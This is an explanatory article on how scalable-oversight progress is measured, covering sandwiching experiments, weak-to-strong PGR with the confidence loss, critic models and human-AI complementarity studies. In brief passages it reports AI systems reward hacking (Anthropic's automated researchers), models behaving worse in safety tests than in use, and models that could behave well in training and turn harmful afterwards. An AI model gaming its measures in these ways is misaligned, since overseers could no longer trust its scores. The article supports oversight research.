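# Measuring progress in scalable oversight: sandwiching gains, performance gap recovered and debate judge accuracy

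## The oversight problem and what a measure of progress must do

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that develops methods for reliably judging or training AI systems more capable than their supervisors. The supervisor may be a person, a team of people or a weaker AI system. Supervision is the feedback that shapes a model's behaviour, in the form of labels that mark answers right or wrong, scores used as rewards in training, or written critiques. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) add that this feedback must stay reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance, the condition that gives the field its name.

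Researchers measure progress on this problem in three ways: the accuracy that non-experts gain when an AI model assists them, the share of a performance gap that a strong model recovers after training on a weak model's labels, and the accuracy of judges who hear AI systems debate. All three measures come from experiments on questions whose answers the experimenters already know, so their value depends on how closely those experiments resemble situations where nobody knows the answer.

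### Why supervising a more capable system is hard

Developers steer language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated behaviour more common and poorly rated behaviour less common. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call this procedure very effective when raters can tell good behaviour from bad, but doubt that it will work when they can't.

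Their example is a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A reviewer has to decide whether the code does what the user wanted and is safe to run, and whether the model answers questions about it honestly. At 500 lines an hour, reading the code once would take 2,000 hours, about a working year. The reviewer could run tests, but tests catch only the faults somebody thought to test for. The reviewer could also ask the model to explain the code, but the explanation would come from the system under review. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the same prospect and notes that models already generate vast amounts of code.

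If the reviewer approves a program with a hidden fault and marks down a sound program that is hard to follow, training on those ratings strengthens whatever habits produced the faulty program. Random mistakes by many raters would partly cancel out, but raters who all miss the same kind of fault push the model in one direction. Burns and colleagues similarly argue that the errors of weak supervisors in general depend on the particular example, which makes them much harder to correct for than uniform noise.

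The model may already have knowledge that the reviewer lacks, which gives some reason for hope. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as further training on a moderate number of good examples, would make it perform well. They call it misaligned if it is capable in this sense but performs poorly when simply asked to do the task. On this view, the supervisor only has to get the model to use abilities it already has. Burns and colleagues offer the intuition that a model that can write complicated code should also know whether that code follows the user's instructions.

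Researchers have tried two ways of drawing that knowledge out. One is to help the supervisor judge better, for instance by having a model criticise another model's output or by splitting a large problem into parts a person can follow. The other is to accept that the supervisor will make mistakes and look for ways to train a model on flawed feedback without teaching it the flaws.

### Proxy tasks

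Oversight matters most on work that nobody can check, where nobody can score the supervisor's judgments either. If a reviewer wrongly approves a million lines of code, there is no answer key to show the mistake. Another obstacle, which Bowman and colleagues noted in 2022, was that AI systems did not yet broadly exceed human abilities, so elaborate oversight methods were often unnecessary and cumbersome for them.

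Researchers avoid both difficulties with proxy tasks, which have known answers and stand in for tasks on which nobody can check the AI system. The experimenters keep these answers, called the ground truth, from the supervisor until they score the result. To recreate the gap in ability, they handicap the supervisor. They may recruit people without the relevant training or set a time limit. Bowman and colleagues, for example, allowed five minutes for questions on a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Burns and colleagues replaced the human supervisor with a small language model.

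This arrangement lets researchers find a supervisor's mistakes by looking up the right answers, instead of waiting for the consequences in the outside world. It also assumes that a method that helps people who lack time will help people whose task is beyond any expert's understanding. That may not be true, because more time would help someone who has had only five minutes with a story, but no amount of time would give the second group what they lack.

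### The three measures

In a sandwiching experiment, the model is more capable at the task than the non-experts who supervise it, and less capable than the experts who check the result. The non-experts stand in for future human supervisors. Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021. The result is usually the sandwiching gain, which is the accuracy of the assisted non-experts minus the accuracy of either the non-experts alone or the model alone, whichever is higher. For example, if non-experts alone get 50% of the questions right on a contract law test, the model alone gets 60%, and non-experts who can consult the model get 72%, the gain is 12 percentage points.

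Performance gap recovered, or PGR, comes from experiments with no human supervisor at all. A weak model labels a set of examples, a strong model trains on those labels, and the researchers compare this strong student with two reference scores:

PGR = (student − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The weak model takes the place of the human overseer. Its own score is the floor, and the ceiling is the score of the same strong model after training on the correct labels. For example, a small model might sort customer complaints with 60% accuracy, while a large model reaches 75% when trained on the small model's labels and 80% when trained on correct labels. The large model has then recovered 15 of a possible 20 points, which is a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.75.

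In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a less capable judge. Judge accuracy is the share of cases in which the judge picks the correct answer, or correctly labels a proposed one. Researchers compare it with accuracy under consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. If judges who have not read a long accident report name the cause correctly in 140 of 200 cases after consultancy and in 160 of 200 after debate, accuracy is 70% under consultancy and 80% under debate. The judge, who hears arguments about evidence they cannot fully examine, stands in for the future supervisor.

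Each substitute has a weakness. Non-experts have human habits of trust and suspicion, but experiments with them are slow. Experiments with small models are quick and cheap, and Burns and colleagues point out that researchers can pair any weak model with any strong one on any task. But they warn that weak models may make different errors from the ones people will make. Debate is harder for the supervisor than working with an ordinary helpful assistant, because one side may have to make the best available case for a wrong answer. Bowman and colleagues consider this an advantage, because even a well-behaved model then produces the misleading arguments that a supervisor of future systems may have to withstand.

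### Floors, ceilings and milestones

Researchers measure progress between a floor, which is the baseline score, and a ceiling, which is the best attainable score. In the contract-law example, the floor is the model's 60% and the ceiling would be the experts' score. In the debate example, the floor is the 70% that judges reach after consultancy, and the ceiling could be the score of a judge with time to study the whole accident report.

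A careless choice of baseline or ceiling can change the result a good deal. If the contract-law researchers had compared the assisted non-experts only with non-experts alone, they would have reported a gain of 22 points, even though anyone could get 10 of those points by copying the model's answers. For PGR, the ceiling needs more care. If the researchers in the complaints example had trained their ceiling model badly, so that it reached 76% instead of 80%, the same student's PGR would have risen to 15 ÷ 16, or about 0.94, without any improvement in supervision. A PGR of 1 means that the student matches what the strong model achieves with correct labels, which may be a mediocre score.

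A milestone is a measurable result, set in advance, that determines whether a research programme has succeeded or failed at a stage. "Judges will answer at least 85% of 500 new questions correctly after debate" comes closer to a milestone than "Debate helps judges" because a reader could check it. Researchers have to set the target before the experiment, since a team that tries ten tasks and then chooses which one to report can nearly always find a success.

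Bowman and colleagues describe success for a whole research programme. In an inner loop, non-experts work on a model until they are convinced that it performs the task well. In an outer loop, experts check the result, and the researchers revise their method and run the inner loop again. The aim is a method with which non-experts succeed on the first attempt, without correction from the experts, across a wide range of tasks and with increasingly capable models. This standard is demanding and sensible, but it does not specify the accuracy, number of tasks or range of models required, so two informed readers could disagree about whether a method had met it.

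### How laboratories use the numbers

AI companies already present figures of this kind as progress. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that AI agents had reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for human researchers, though the agents' best method brought no statistically significant improvement on a production model. The company said progress on such experiments might lead to methods for keeping much more capable models aligned. In August it also reported what share of the gap between a model's score on deception tests and a perfect score had been closed.

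OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on December 3, states that "We cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it." OpenAI uses static evaluations (fixed tests for known risks), monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which auditors stress-test a model's alignment. It also explains where each method falls short. These methods examine how a particular model behaves, whereas sandwiching, PGR and debate examine a way of supervising models. The two kinds of measurement depend on each other, because a score for good behaviour is only as reliable as the person or system that grades it.

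A reasonable test can fail to predict how a model behaves in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had not captured. The company paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and found that all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its scores, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved them substantially in opposite directions. Both studies concern safety tests, but oversight experiments also rely on constructed tasks to predict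 behaviour elsewhere.

### Four questions to ask of any result

Anyone who reads that a sandwiching gain, a PGR or a judge's accuracy has gone up can ask whether the result holds on other tasks and when someone optimises for it, whether the answers could have leaked, and whether the result is evidence about systems that no person can check.

The first large set of PGR results shows why we need to ask about other tasks. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, they typically recovered about half of the gap on standard language tests. They did far worse on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, although of the tasks they tried, that one is closest to how developers train models. None of their improved methods worked consistently in every setting.

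Leakage is information about the right answers that reaches the supervisor, the student or the researchers by a route that wouldn't exist in the real problem. It can be indirect. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they have already seen many examples of people doing the kinds of task that researchers use as tests. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage, and suspect that it makes a strong model's knowledge artificially easy to draw out. Future models may have knowledge that no person wrote down, which could be harder to draw out.

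Optimisation becomes a problem once a number becomes a target. Anthropic caught some of its automated researchers reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing better at what the score is meant to measure. Human researchers can do a milder version of this without intending to cheat, if they try fifty variants of a method against the same answers and keep the best. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees the same uncertainty in the alignment benchmarks that companies publish, because it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game them.

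No experiment can directly test whether a result carries over to systems whose work people cannot check, because every score requires a ground truth and people lack one for those systems. Researchers can only argue from how closely their experiments resemble that situation, and the known differences are reasons for less optimism. Burns and colleagues expect future models to represent human behaviour in detail, which would make it easy for a model to learn to reproduce its supervisors' mistakes along with their good judgements. The strong models in their experiments may not have represented their weak supervisors in similar detail, and so may have had less opportunity to copy their errors. If so, a PGR measured today overstates what the same method would recover under human supervision.

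## Measuring how much an AI assistant helps non-experts

When Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021, her main example was medical advice. GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, had been trained on a vast amount of text about illness and treatment, and Cotra thought it could probably give better advice than strangers on an internet forum. But it was trained to continue a text as the likely author would, so it might well answer a question about symptoms as an ill-informed forum user would. Someone who knew too little medicine to give equally good advice would have to get the model to produce its best advice, and would have no obvious way to tell whether it had.

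Cotra wanted researchers to practise on this small version of the oversight problem before they faced the large one. She argued that engineers in most fields learn by building prototypes, while much research on making AI systems do what people intend consisted of theory or experiments in small artificial games. Researchers who worked with large models on useful tasks would have to settle practical matters, such as how to choose and train the people who give feedback. They might also find serious problems while models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe. She accepted that this work might do little about the danger she found scariest, a model that behaves well during training and turns harmful afterwards.

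One early critic compared the non-expert to a business owner who hires a lawyer to draft a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but an owner who is also an expert in contracts will usually write a better contract than the two together. The critic pointed out that people have had centuries to solve this problem and still haven't solved it.

### The procedure

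1. Researchers choose a task that experts do well and that both non-experts and the model do badly when left to themselves. The model should already have most of the knowledge that the task requires.
2. They bar the non-experts from any help from experts, including anything experts have written on the subject.
3. The non-experts question the model or train it, until they are convinced that it gives reliable answers.
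4. Only then do experts check the results. In a simpler version, researchers compare the results with known answers.
5. The researchers revise the method and run the experiment again.

The exercise is hard because the non-experts aren't allowed expert help. If they had answers marked by experts, they could train the model to agree with the experts, but nobody will have such answers for tasks beyond every expert. For the same reason, the non-experts have to decide for themselves when to stop, and they learn only afterwards whether they were right.

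### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran the first test of the design in 2022, using a simplified version. Their participants could talk to the model but not train it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One task was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions drawn largely from practice exams for school, university and professional students. The other was QuALITY, which tests comprehension of short stories. A five-minute limit kept participants from reading a story in full.

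Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five people for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. The assistant was a chat model with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), trained on human feedback to be helpful. Participants chose what to ask it and could restart the conversation if they suspected that a confident-sounding answer was false.

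| Average accuracy | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Non-experts with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In the best prompting method, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times and answered from the version that an automatic scorer rated highest. The expert figure for MMLU is a guess at what a committee of specialists would score, while the QuALITY figure comes from people who had no time limit. Combining the assisted participants' answers in a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy to 78.0% on MMLU and 86.0% on QuALITY.

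Participants also reported their confidence, which allowed the researchers to measure calibration, or how closely confidence matched accuracy. Calibration matters for oversight because a supervisor has to know which judgments to rely on. On QuALITY, the assistant reduced the average mismatch from 17 points to 7. On MMLU, it doubled the mismatch from 6 points to 12, because average confidence rose from 54% to 80% while accuracy rose only from 57% to 75%. Even where the MMLU vote reached its maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

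Participants worked out their own ways of checking the assistant. On MMLU they learned to trust its facts more than its long chains of reasoning, and some asked about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question in a new conversation to catch contradictions. On QuALITY they asked for quotations and looked them up in the story. Looking up quotations is a much stronger check, but people can't use it when they can't understand the evidence.

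Two of the researchers' choices weaken the result. They excluded one participant who had scored 84% on MMLU without help and another who had scored 89% on QuALITY, because the design needs people who lack something the model can supply. Including these two would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY, still below the model's best scores, but might have shown that the assistant does little for capable people. The researchers also revealed the correct answer after every question, which nobody could do for someone supervising future systems. Participants probably learned little from this, since their accuracy with the assistant improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves.

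Bowman and colleagues concluded that suitable tasks existed and that an unreliable model could help people with them. They did not think plain conversation would be good enough for supervising more capable systems. Participants sometimes accepted confidently stated falsehoods they could not check. The web also has many multiple-choice questions, so the model had in effect been trained for the test, whereas oversight matters most on work unlike anything in a model's training.

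### Three scores from the same answers

The MMLU results yield three different measures of success:

- **Gain over the non-experts alone:** 75.4 − 57.2 = 18.2 points.
- **Sandwiching gain, over the better baseline:** 75.4 − 65.6 = 9.8 points.
- **Share of the distance from non-experts to experts:** 18.2 ÷ (90.0 − 57.2) = 55%.

Participants who copied the model's best answers would have scored 65.6%. That is 8.4 points above their unaided score and 26% of the way to the experts, but the sandwiching gain would have been zero. Of the three scores, only the sandwiching gain shows whether a person working with the model does better than someone who trusts it completely, because copying cannot raise the gain above zero.

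Researchers could instead measure the gap to expert accuracy from the model's 65.6%, which gives 40% of the gap closed. This removes the credit for copying the model's answers, but the result still depends on a guess about how well experts would score. If they would score 85%, the share rises to 51% for the same answers.

The sandwiching gain has its own weakness, because it depends on how hard the researchers tried to get good answers from the model alone. Compared with the model's direct answers, the MMLU gain would be 18.2 points, but almost half of that disappears when the model is prompted better. A vote among assisted participants also needs to be compared with a vote among unaided ones. The unaided vote scored 66.0% on MMLU, slightly above the model's best score, so the gain for the assisted vote is 78.0 − 66.0 = 12 points. With 100 questions, the standard error (the typical size of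 chance variation) of a score near 78% is about 4 points, so chance alone is unlikely to produce a gain of 12 points but could easily produce one of 3 or 4.

### Replacing the non-experts with a weaker model

In 2022 Bowman estimated that each question in a sandwiching experiment would take a participant at least tens of minutes, and that setting up a study large enough for clear results usually took several weeks. Bowman therefore suggested artificial sandwiching, in which a deliberately limited language model replaces the non-expert, so that researchers can try a new method in hours. For example, a model that can only read short texts might have to answer questions about a long document by cross-examining an assistant that can read all of it.

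In artificial sandwiching, two models of the same kind may differ only in ability. The weaker one then does best by asking the stronger one for the answer and repeating it, and researchers learn nothing about oversight. They therefore have to introduce a conflict on purpose. Debate does this by making one side argue for a wrong answer. Another suggestion was to pair a weak chess program with a strong one that sometimes recommends subtly losing moves, and see whether the weak program could still learn from it. Bowman saw artificial sandwiching as a quick check on methods that researchers would later try with people, and kept ordinary sandwiching as the priority.

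### Assistants that write criticism

An assistant can also help by pointing out faults in someone else's answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries of stories and articles. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. Human writers had made some of the summaries deliberately misleading by planting a flaw in each, and assisted readers also found those flaws 50% more often.

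This is a gain over people alone, but most of the flaws that assisted readers reported came straight from the model's critiques, so we can't tell from this result how much the readers added. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that even large models could recognise some flawed answers without being able to describe the flaw. If so, written critiques don't make full use of a model's ability to detect flaws.

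McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code. They paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written, and trained a critic called CriticGPT to find them. It caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

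But CriticGPT also invented bugs. A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an imaginary one. A critic that flagged every line would catch every bug but be useless. On programs with naturally occurring errors, reviewers who worked with CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than reviewers alone, and about as complete as CriticGPT's own. They made fewer invented or trivial complaints than CriticGPT, though more than unaided reviewers. The reviewers' contribution was therefore to remove false alarms, which a count of bugs caught doesn't measure.

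McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When it raised a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who saw no critique lowered the rating that much in only 6% of cases. Persuasion may explain some of the difference, because the contractors read the critique before judging the answer. The experiment also did not test whether ratings made with a critic's help train a better model, which the researchers considered the ideal test but too expensive to run.

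### Whether the pair still beats the model alone

Models have improved a great deal since 2022, with no improvement among unaided crowd workers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety research, still sets the aim that a well-designed team of a person and an AI should outperform either alone. It also warns of over-reliance, in which a rater given a ready-made answer and a persuasive explanation always accepts the answer.

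Bean, Payne and colleagues tested something close to Cotra's original example. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), they gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and randomly assigned some of them a language model as an assistant. Models by then had nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, but people with a model did worse than the model alone. The sandwiching gain was negative. When the researchers read 30 of the conversations, they saw that participants had often given the model incomplete or incorrect information, so part of the loss arose before the model had given any advice. The models had also sometimes misled participants.

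Fact-checking gave a more favourable result. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked crowd workers and an AI fact-checker whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of the workers was right 80.6% of the time. The researchers then sampled the AI's verdict up to 50 times per sentence, and handed a sentence to people when no more than 62% of the verdicts agreed. On those 280 sentences, the workers were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, so the combination reached 89.3% accuracy overall.

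Help from the AI raised this further, but only when workers saw just its search results and the quotations it had selected. When they saw its verdict and reasoning, they did better where the AI was right but worse where it was wrong. With only the search results and quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and did not fall where it was wrong. This brought the combination to 91.3%, 3.6 points above the AI alone. The researchers picked the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used for scoring, so the true gain may be slightly smaller.

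In a later round, the workers had become better at the task and the evidence no longer helped them. Showing them the full output, including the verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were alone. For this reason, Jain and colleagues call the combination of human and AI strengths a moving target.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried similar methods on a much wider range of questions, including long stories, graduate-level science and the detection of deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 68.9%, and a majority vote of crowd workers scored 49.9%. The best combination scored 69.3%, but the study was far too small to distinguish its 0.4-point lead over the model alone from chance.

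On the questions where the model was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. This is technically a positive sandwiching gain, but the difference from the model is only about one question in 122. Most of the improvement came from people accepting the model's answers when they were correct. On questions the model got wrong, the change was not statistically significant, so there was little sign that people had become better at rejecting bad answers.

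Behind any sandwiching gain over a model there are therefore two quantities, which Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured separately. One is the share of questions on which people are right and the model is wrong, and the other is the share on which people are wrong and the model is right. The gain over the model is the first minus the second:

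gain over the model = (people right, model wrong) − (people wrong, model right)

The researchers collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, many of them close to real oversight work, such as spotting sabotage by an AI agent or deciding whether its plan is safe. Working alone, people scored 62.5% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet scored 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions (useful corrections), and the reverse held on 15.5% (harmful corrections), which gives a gain of −2.8 points. The researchers then gave people up to three of Sonnet's candidate answers, each with a short explanation. Useful corrections fell to about 7.1% of questions and harmful ones to about 10.7%, for a gain of −3.6 points. The gain fell by only 0.8 points, but people made over 40% fewer of the useful corrections that make them worth consulting.

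A second assistant, based on Gemini, split each task into smaller parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. People with this help scored 64.5%, about a point more than Gemini alone and slightly less than Sonnet alone. They too corrected fewer of the model's mistakes. These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the assisted groups because neither assistant could search the web, while the models working alone could on two of the eight sets of questions. Shi and colleagues also kept only tasks on which a test model scored below 70%, and such tasks are becoming scarce.

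People could still add a great deal in principle. Someone who always knew whether to believe Sonnet or the unaided group would score 78.0%, and people's and models' mistakes overlapped less than two models' mistakes did. But nobody has found a reliable way to make that choice. The researchers tried 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and assistance. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average was 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

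The loss of corrections could cause harm in practice. Shi and colleagues asked people to check detailed plans for safety. Unaided groups correctly judged 89.7% of the unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% with the two assistants. Accuracy on safe plans went up with the assistants.

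## Measuring how much a strong model recovers from weak training labels

Weak-to-strong experiments measure how much a stronger model can learn from a supervisor's flawed judgments, without trying to improve those judgments as sandwiching experiments do. Burns and colleagues introduced the design at OpenAI in December 2023, using a series of language models with the same general architecture and training text as GPT-4. Training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor in their results is a small member of this series, not GPT-2 itself.

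These models had only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict the next word across a vast collection of text. The experiments add fine-tuning, a much shorter round of training on a single task.

### The three training runs

1. The researchers fine-tune a small model on correct labels for half of a dataset. This weak supervisor then labels the other half.
2. They fine-tune a large model on the supervisor's labels. This strong student never sees a correct label.
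3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, meant to represent everything the large model can do on the task.

All three models then take the same test. PGR is the share of the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling that the student closes. A student that reproduced its supervisor's answers exactly would have a PGR of 0.

In a small experiment with images, Burns and colleagues used labels from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to train simple classifiers on top of two stronger vision models. AlexNet's labels were 56.6% accurate. The first student scored 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, and the second scored 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%.

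- **First student:** (60.7 − 56.6) ÷ (63.7 − 56.6) = 0.58
- **Second student:** (64.2 − 56.6) ÷ (74.9 − 56.6) = 0.42

The second student is the better classifier but has the lower PGR because it had a larger performance gap to recover. PGR measures how much of a model's ability the weak labels brought out, so readers can't use it to choose between two students.

### Results on three kinds of task

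| Task | PGR with plain training | Effect of a larger student | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Typically about 50% for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor | PGR rises | Confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps in size | PGR falls | Training through intermediate models |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, rarely above 20% | Little change | Extra training on the text of the replies |

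The language datasets covered subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. Burns and colleagues turned every item into a yes-or-no question, with about as many yes answers as no answers, so guessing would score 50%. Students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing, and even with very weak supervisors, much larger students recovered more than 20% of the gap.

In the chess task, the model had to find the best first move in a puzzle. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap. Some students with very weak supervisors also found the right move less often than the same model did before any training on puzzles, so the weak labels had made them worse. Such a student can still have a positive PGR, because the floor is the supervisor's score and the student only has to beat that. Researchers therefore also need to report how the strong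 model performs without the weak labels, just as they need the score of the model alone to calculate a sandwiching gain.

The third task was reward modelling. A reward model predicts which of two replies a person would prefer, and developers use its scores to train a chatbot. Burns and colleagues used the training data for ChatGPT's reward models, and PGR stayed low even when supervisor and student were close in size. They could not explain why plain training worked so much better on the language datasets.

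The researchers raised PGR on this task by 10 to 20 percentage points by first training the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without showing it which reply people had preferred. The ceiling model received the same extra training, so the comparison was fair. PGR reached 30 to 40% only when the researchers also used correct labels to choose when to stop training, which is impossible without an answer key.

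In bootstrapping, a weak model trains a slightly stronger one, which labels data for the next, and so on up to the largest. Burns and colleagues tried this on chess, using two intermediate models and a new set of 50,000 puzzles at each step. Bootstrapping raised PGR most for the largest students, and it helped because plain training on chess worked well when the gap between teacher and student was small but badly when it was large. Large gaps were not a problem on the language datasets, where preliminary tests found only small improvements from bootstrapping. On reward modelling they found none. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) later tested bootstrapping with GPT-3.5-turbo as the intermediate model and GPT-4o-mini as the final student. The student picked up somewhat less of the weak model's inaccuracy, but still too much.

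### The confidence loss

The largest improvement came from a change to the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. In plain training, the penalty depends only on how far the student's answer is from the supervisor's. The confidence loss adds a second term that rewards the student for being sure of its own answer, including when the supervisor disagrees:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(s, w) + α × CE(s, ŝ)

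Here s is the student's probability that the answer is "yes", w is the supervisor's probability, and ŝ is the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for the mismatch between a prediction and its target. The weight α determines how much the student's own view counts. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The student gives a probability for each example in a batch.
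2. The training program rounds the higher half of these probabilities to 1 and the lower half to 0.
3. It calculates the two penalties and adjusts the student to reduce their weighted sum.
4. Over the first fifth of training, α rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others, so the student begins by learning the task from the weak labels.

The formula is equivalent to training on a single blended target, (1 − α)w + αŝ. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1. Plain training would pull the student down towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training instead pushes the student's probability up slightly. The same thing happens when the student is wrong, so the method can only help if the student's early predictions are mostly better than the supervisor's labels.

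With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. GPT-4 trained this way on GPT-2-level labels typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Burns and colleagues had adjusted the method on smaller models and eight of the datasets, so tuning on GPT-4 alone does not explain the GPT-4 results. For smaller students, the method did slightly worse than plain training, and it did not work on the chatbot preferences.

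The rounding rule also assumes that half of the test answers are "yes", which was true because the researchers had balanced the datasets. They report that this made little difference in most cases but a significant one in a few. With unbalanced data, they would have to estimate the proportion of "yes" answers from the weak labels. The rule is also practical only where there are few possible answers.

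The researchers tried many other ways to stop a student from fitting its supervisor's errors, including several standard methods for limiting how closely a model fits its training data, but none helped consistently. Keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels helped when the labels were very poor, around 60% accurate, but stopped helping once they were 70 to 80% accurate.

### Replication with public models

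The models behind these results belong to OpenAI, so outside researchers have had to use others. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B (about half a billion parameters) as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B (about eight billion) as the student. The group used the original 22 datasets, one of them in two versions, and added two more.

The student beat its supervisor on 21 of the 25 datasets. The other four were uninformative because supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect, leaving no gap to recover. EleutherAI scored the models by how reliably they ranked right answers above wrong ones, not by accuracy, so its PGR values are not directly comparable with OpenAI's. The basic finding that students outperform their supervisors on language tasks still held for models from different developers.

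EleutherAI found less support for the added methods. It had the trained student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the new labels, tried two other changes to the loss, and used simple classifiers on the student's internal activations to replace or remove suspicious labels. None of these reliably helped. The confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of the 21 informative datasets, but two statistical tests that accounted for the size of the differences gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, which is weak evidence of a typical benefit.

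This does not contradict the rise to nearly 80%, because EleutherAI estimated that its two models would fall in a range of OpenAI's chart where the original confidence loss also had little effect. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found only a slight improvement with models from the GPT-2 series, although it gave the student's own predictions a weight of just 0.2. The evidence for the large gain therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's experiments with much bigger gaps between models.

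Better methods can still recover most of the gap with small models, however. The AI agents in Anthropic's 2026 experiment reached a PGR of 0.97 with a similar pair.

### Why a student can beat its teacher

Training rewards the student for matching its supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. With unlimited examples and enough training, the student should learn to imitate the supervisor perfectly and have a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so the students must have copied some of the errors. They also found that in reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data.

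Larger students, however, copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. This is probably because the errors come from crude rules that the large model does not use. Suppose a small model judges film reviews by counting positive words, and so labels "I wanted to love this beautiful film" as favourable. A large model already represents the reviewer's actual opinion, and needs only a small adjustment to report it, which matches most of the labels. To reproduce the mistakes, it would also have to learn the word-counting rule.

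Burns and colleagues tested this by changing the kind of errors in the labels while keeping the number the same. In one experiment on science questions, the supervisor was a simple classifier that used a subset of the student's own internal features, so the student could easily reproduce its mistakes. The student was barely more accurate than this supervisor. When trained on equally accurate labels with random errors, the student was substantially more accurate than its labels, because the errors had no pattern to learn.

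A more extreme test included the supervisor's opinion in every question. The student could then match its training labels by copying that opinion, and average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046. Two supervisors with the same accuracy can therefore produce very different PGRs.

Fine-tuning a strong model on weak labels can also make the correct answers easier to extract from its internal activations. On a selection of the language datasets, the researchers used correct labels to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes those activations as input. The probe was 72% accurate on the original strong model and 78% accurate after that model had been fine-tuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. The weakly fine-tuned model's own answers were still less accurate than the probe's.

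### Disagreement and gain

If the student improves by refusing to copy errors, its improvement should be related to how often it disagrees with its supervisor. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved such a relationship for tasks where a model predicts a number and the penalty is the squared error. They call the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the weak labels the misfit, and show that

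student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 6. The proof treats each set of predictions as a point in space. Let W be the supervisor's predictions, S the student's and T the truth. Training selects S as the point closest to W among all the predictions the student can make. The distances are related by

|W − T|² = |W − S|² + |S − T|² + 2(W − S)·(S − T)

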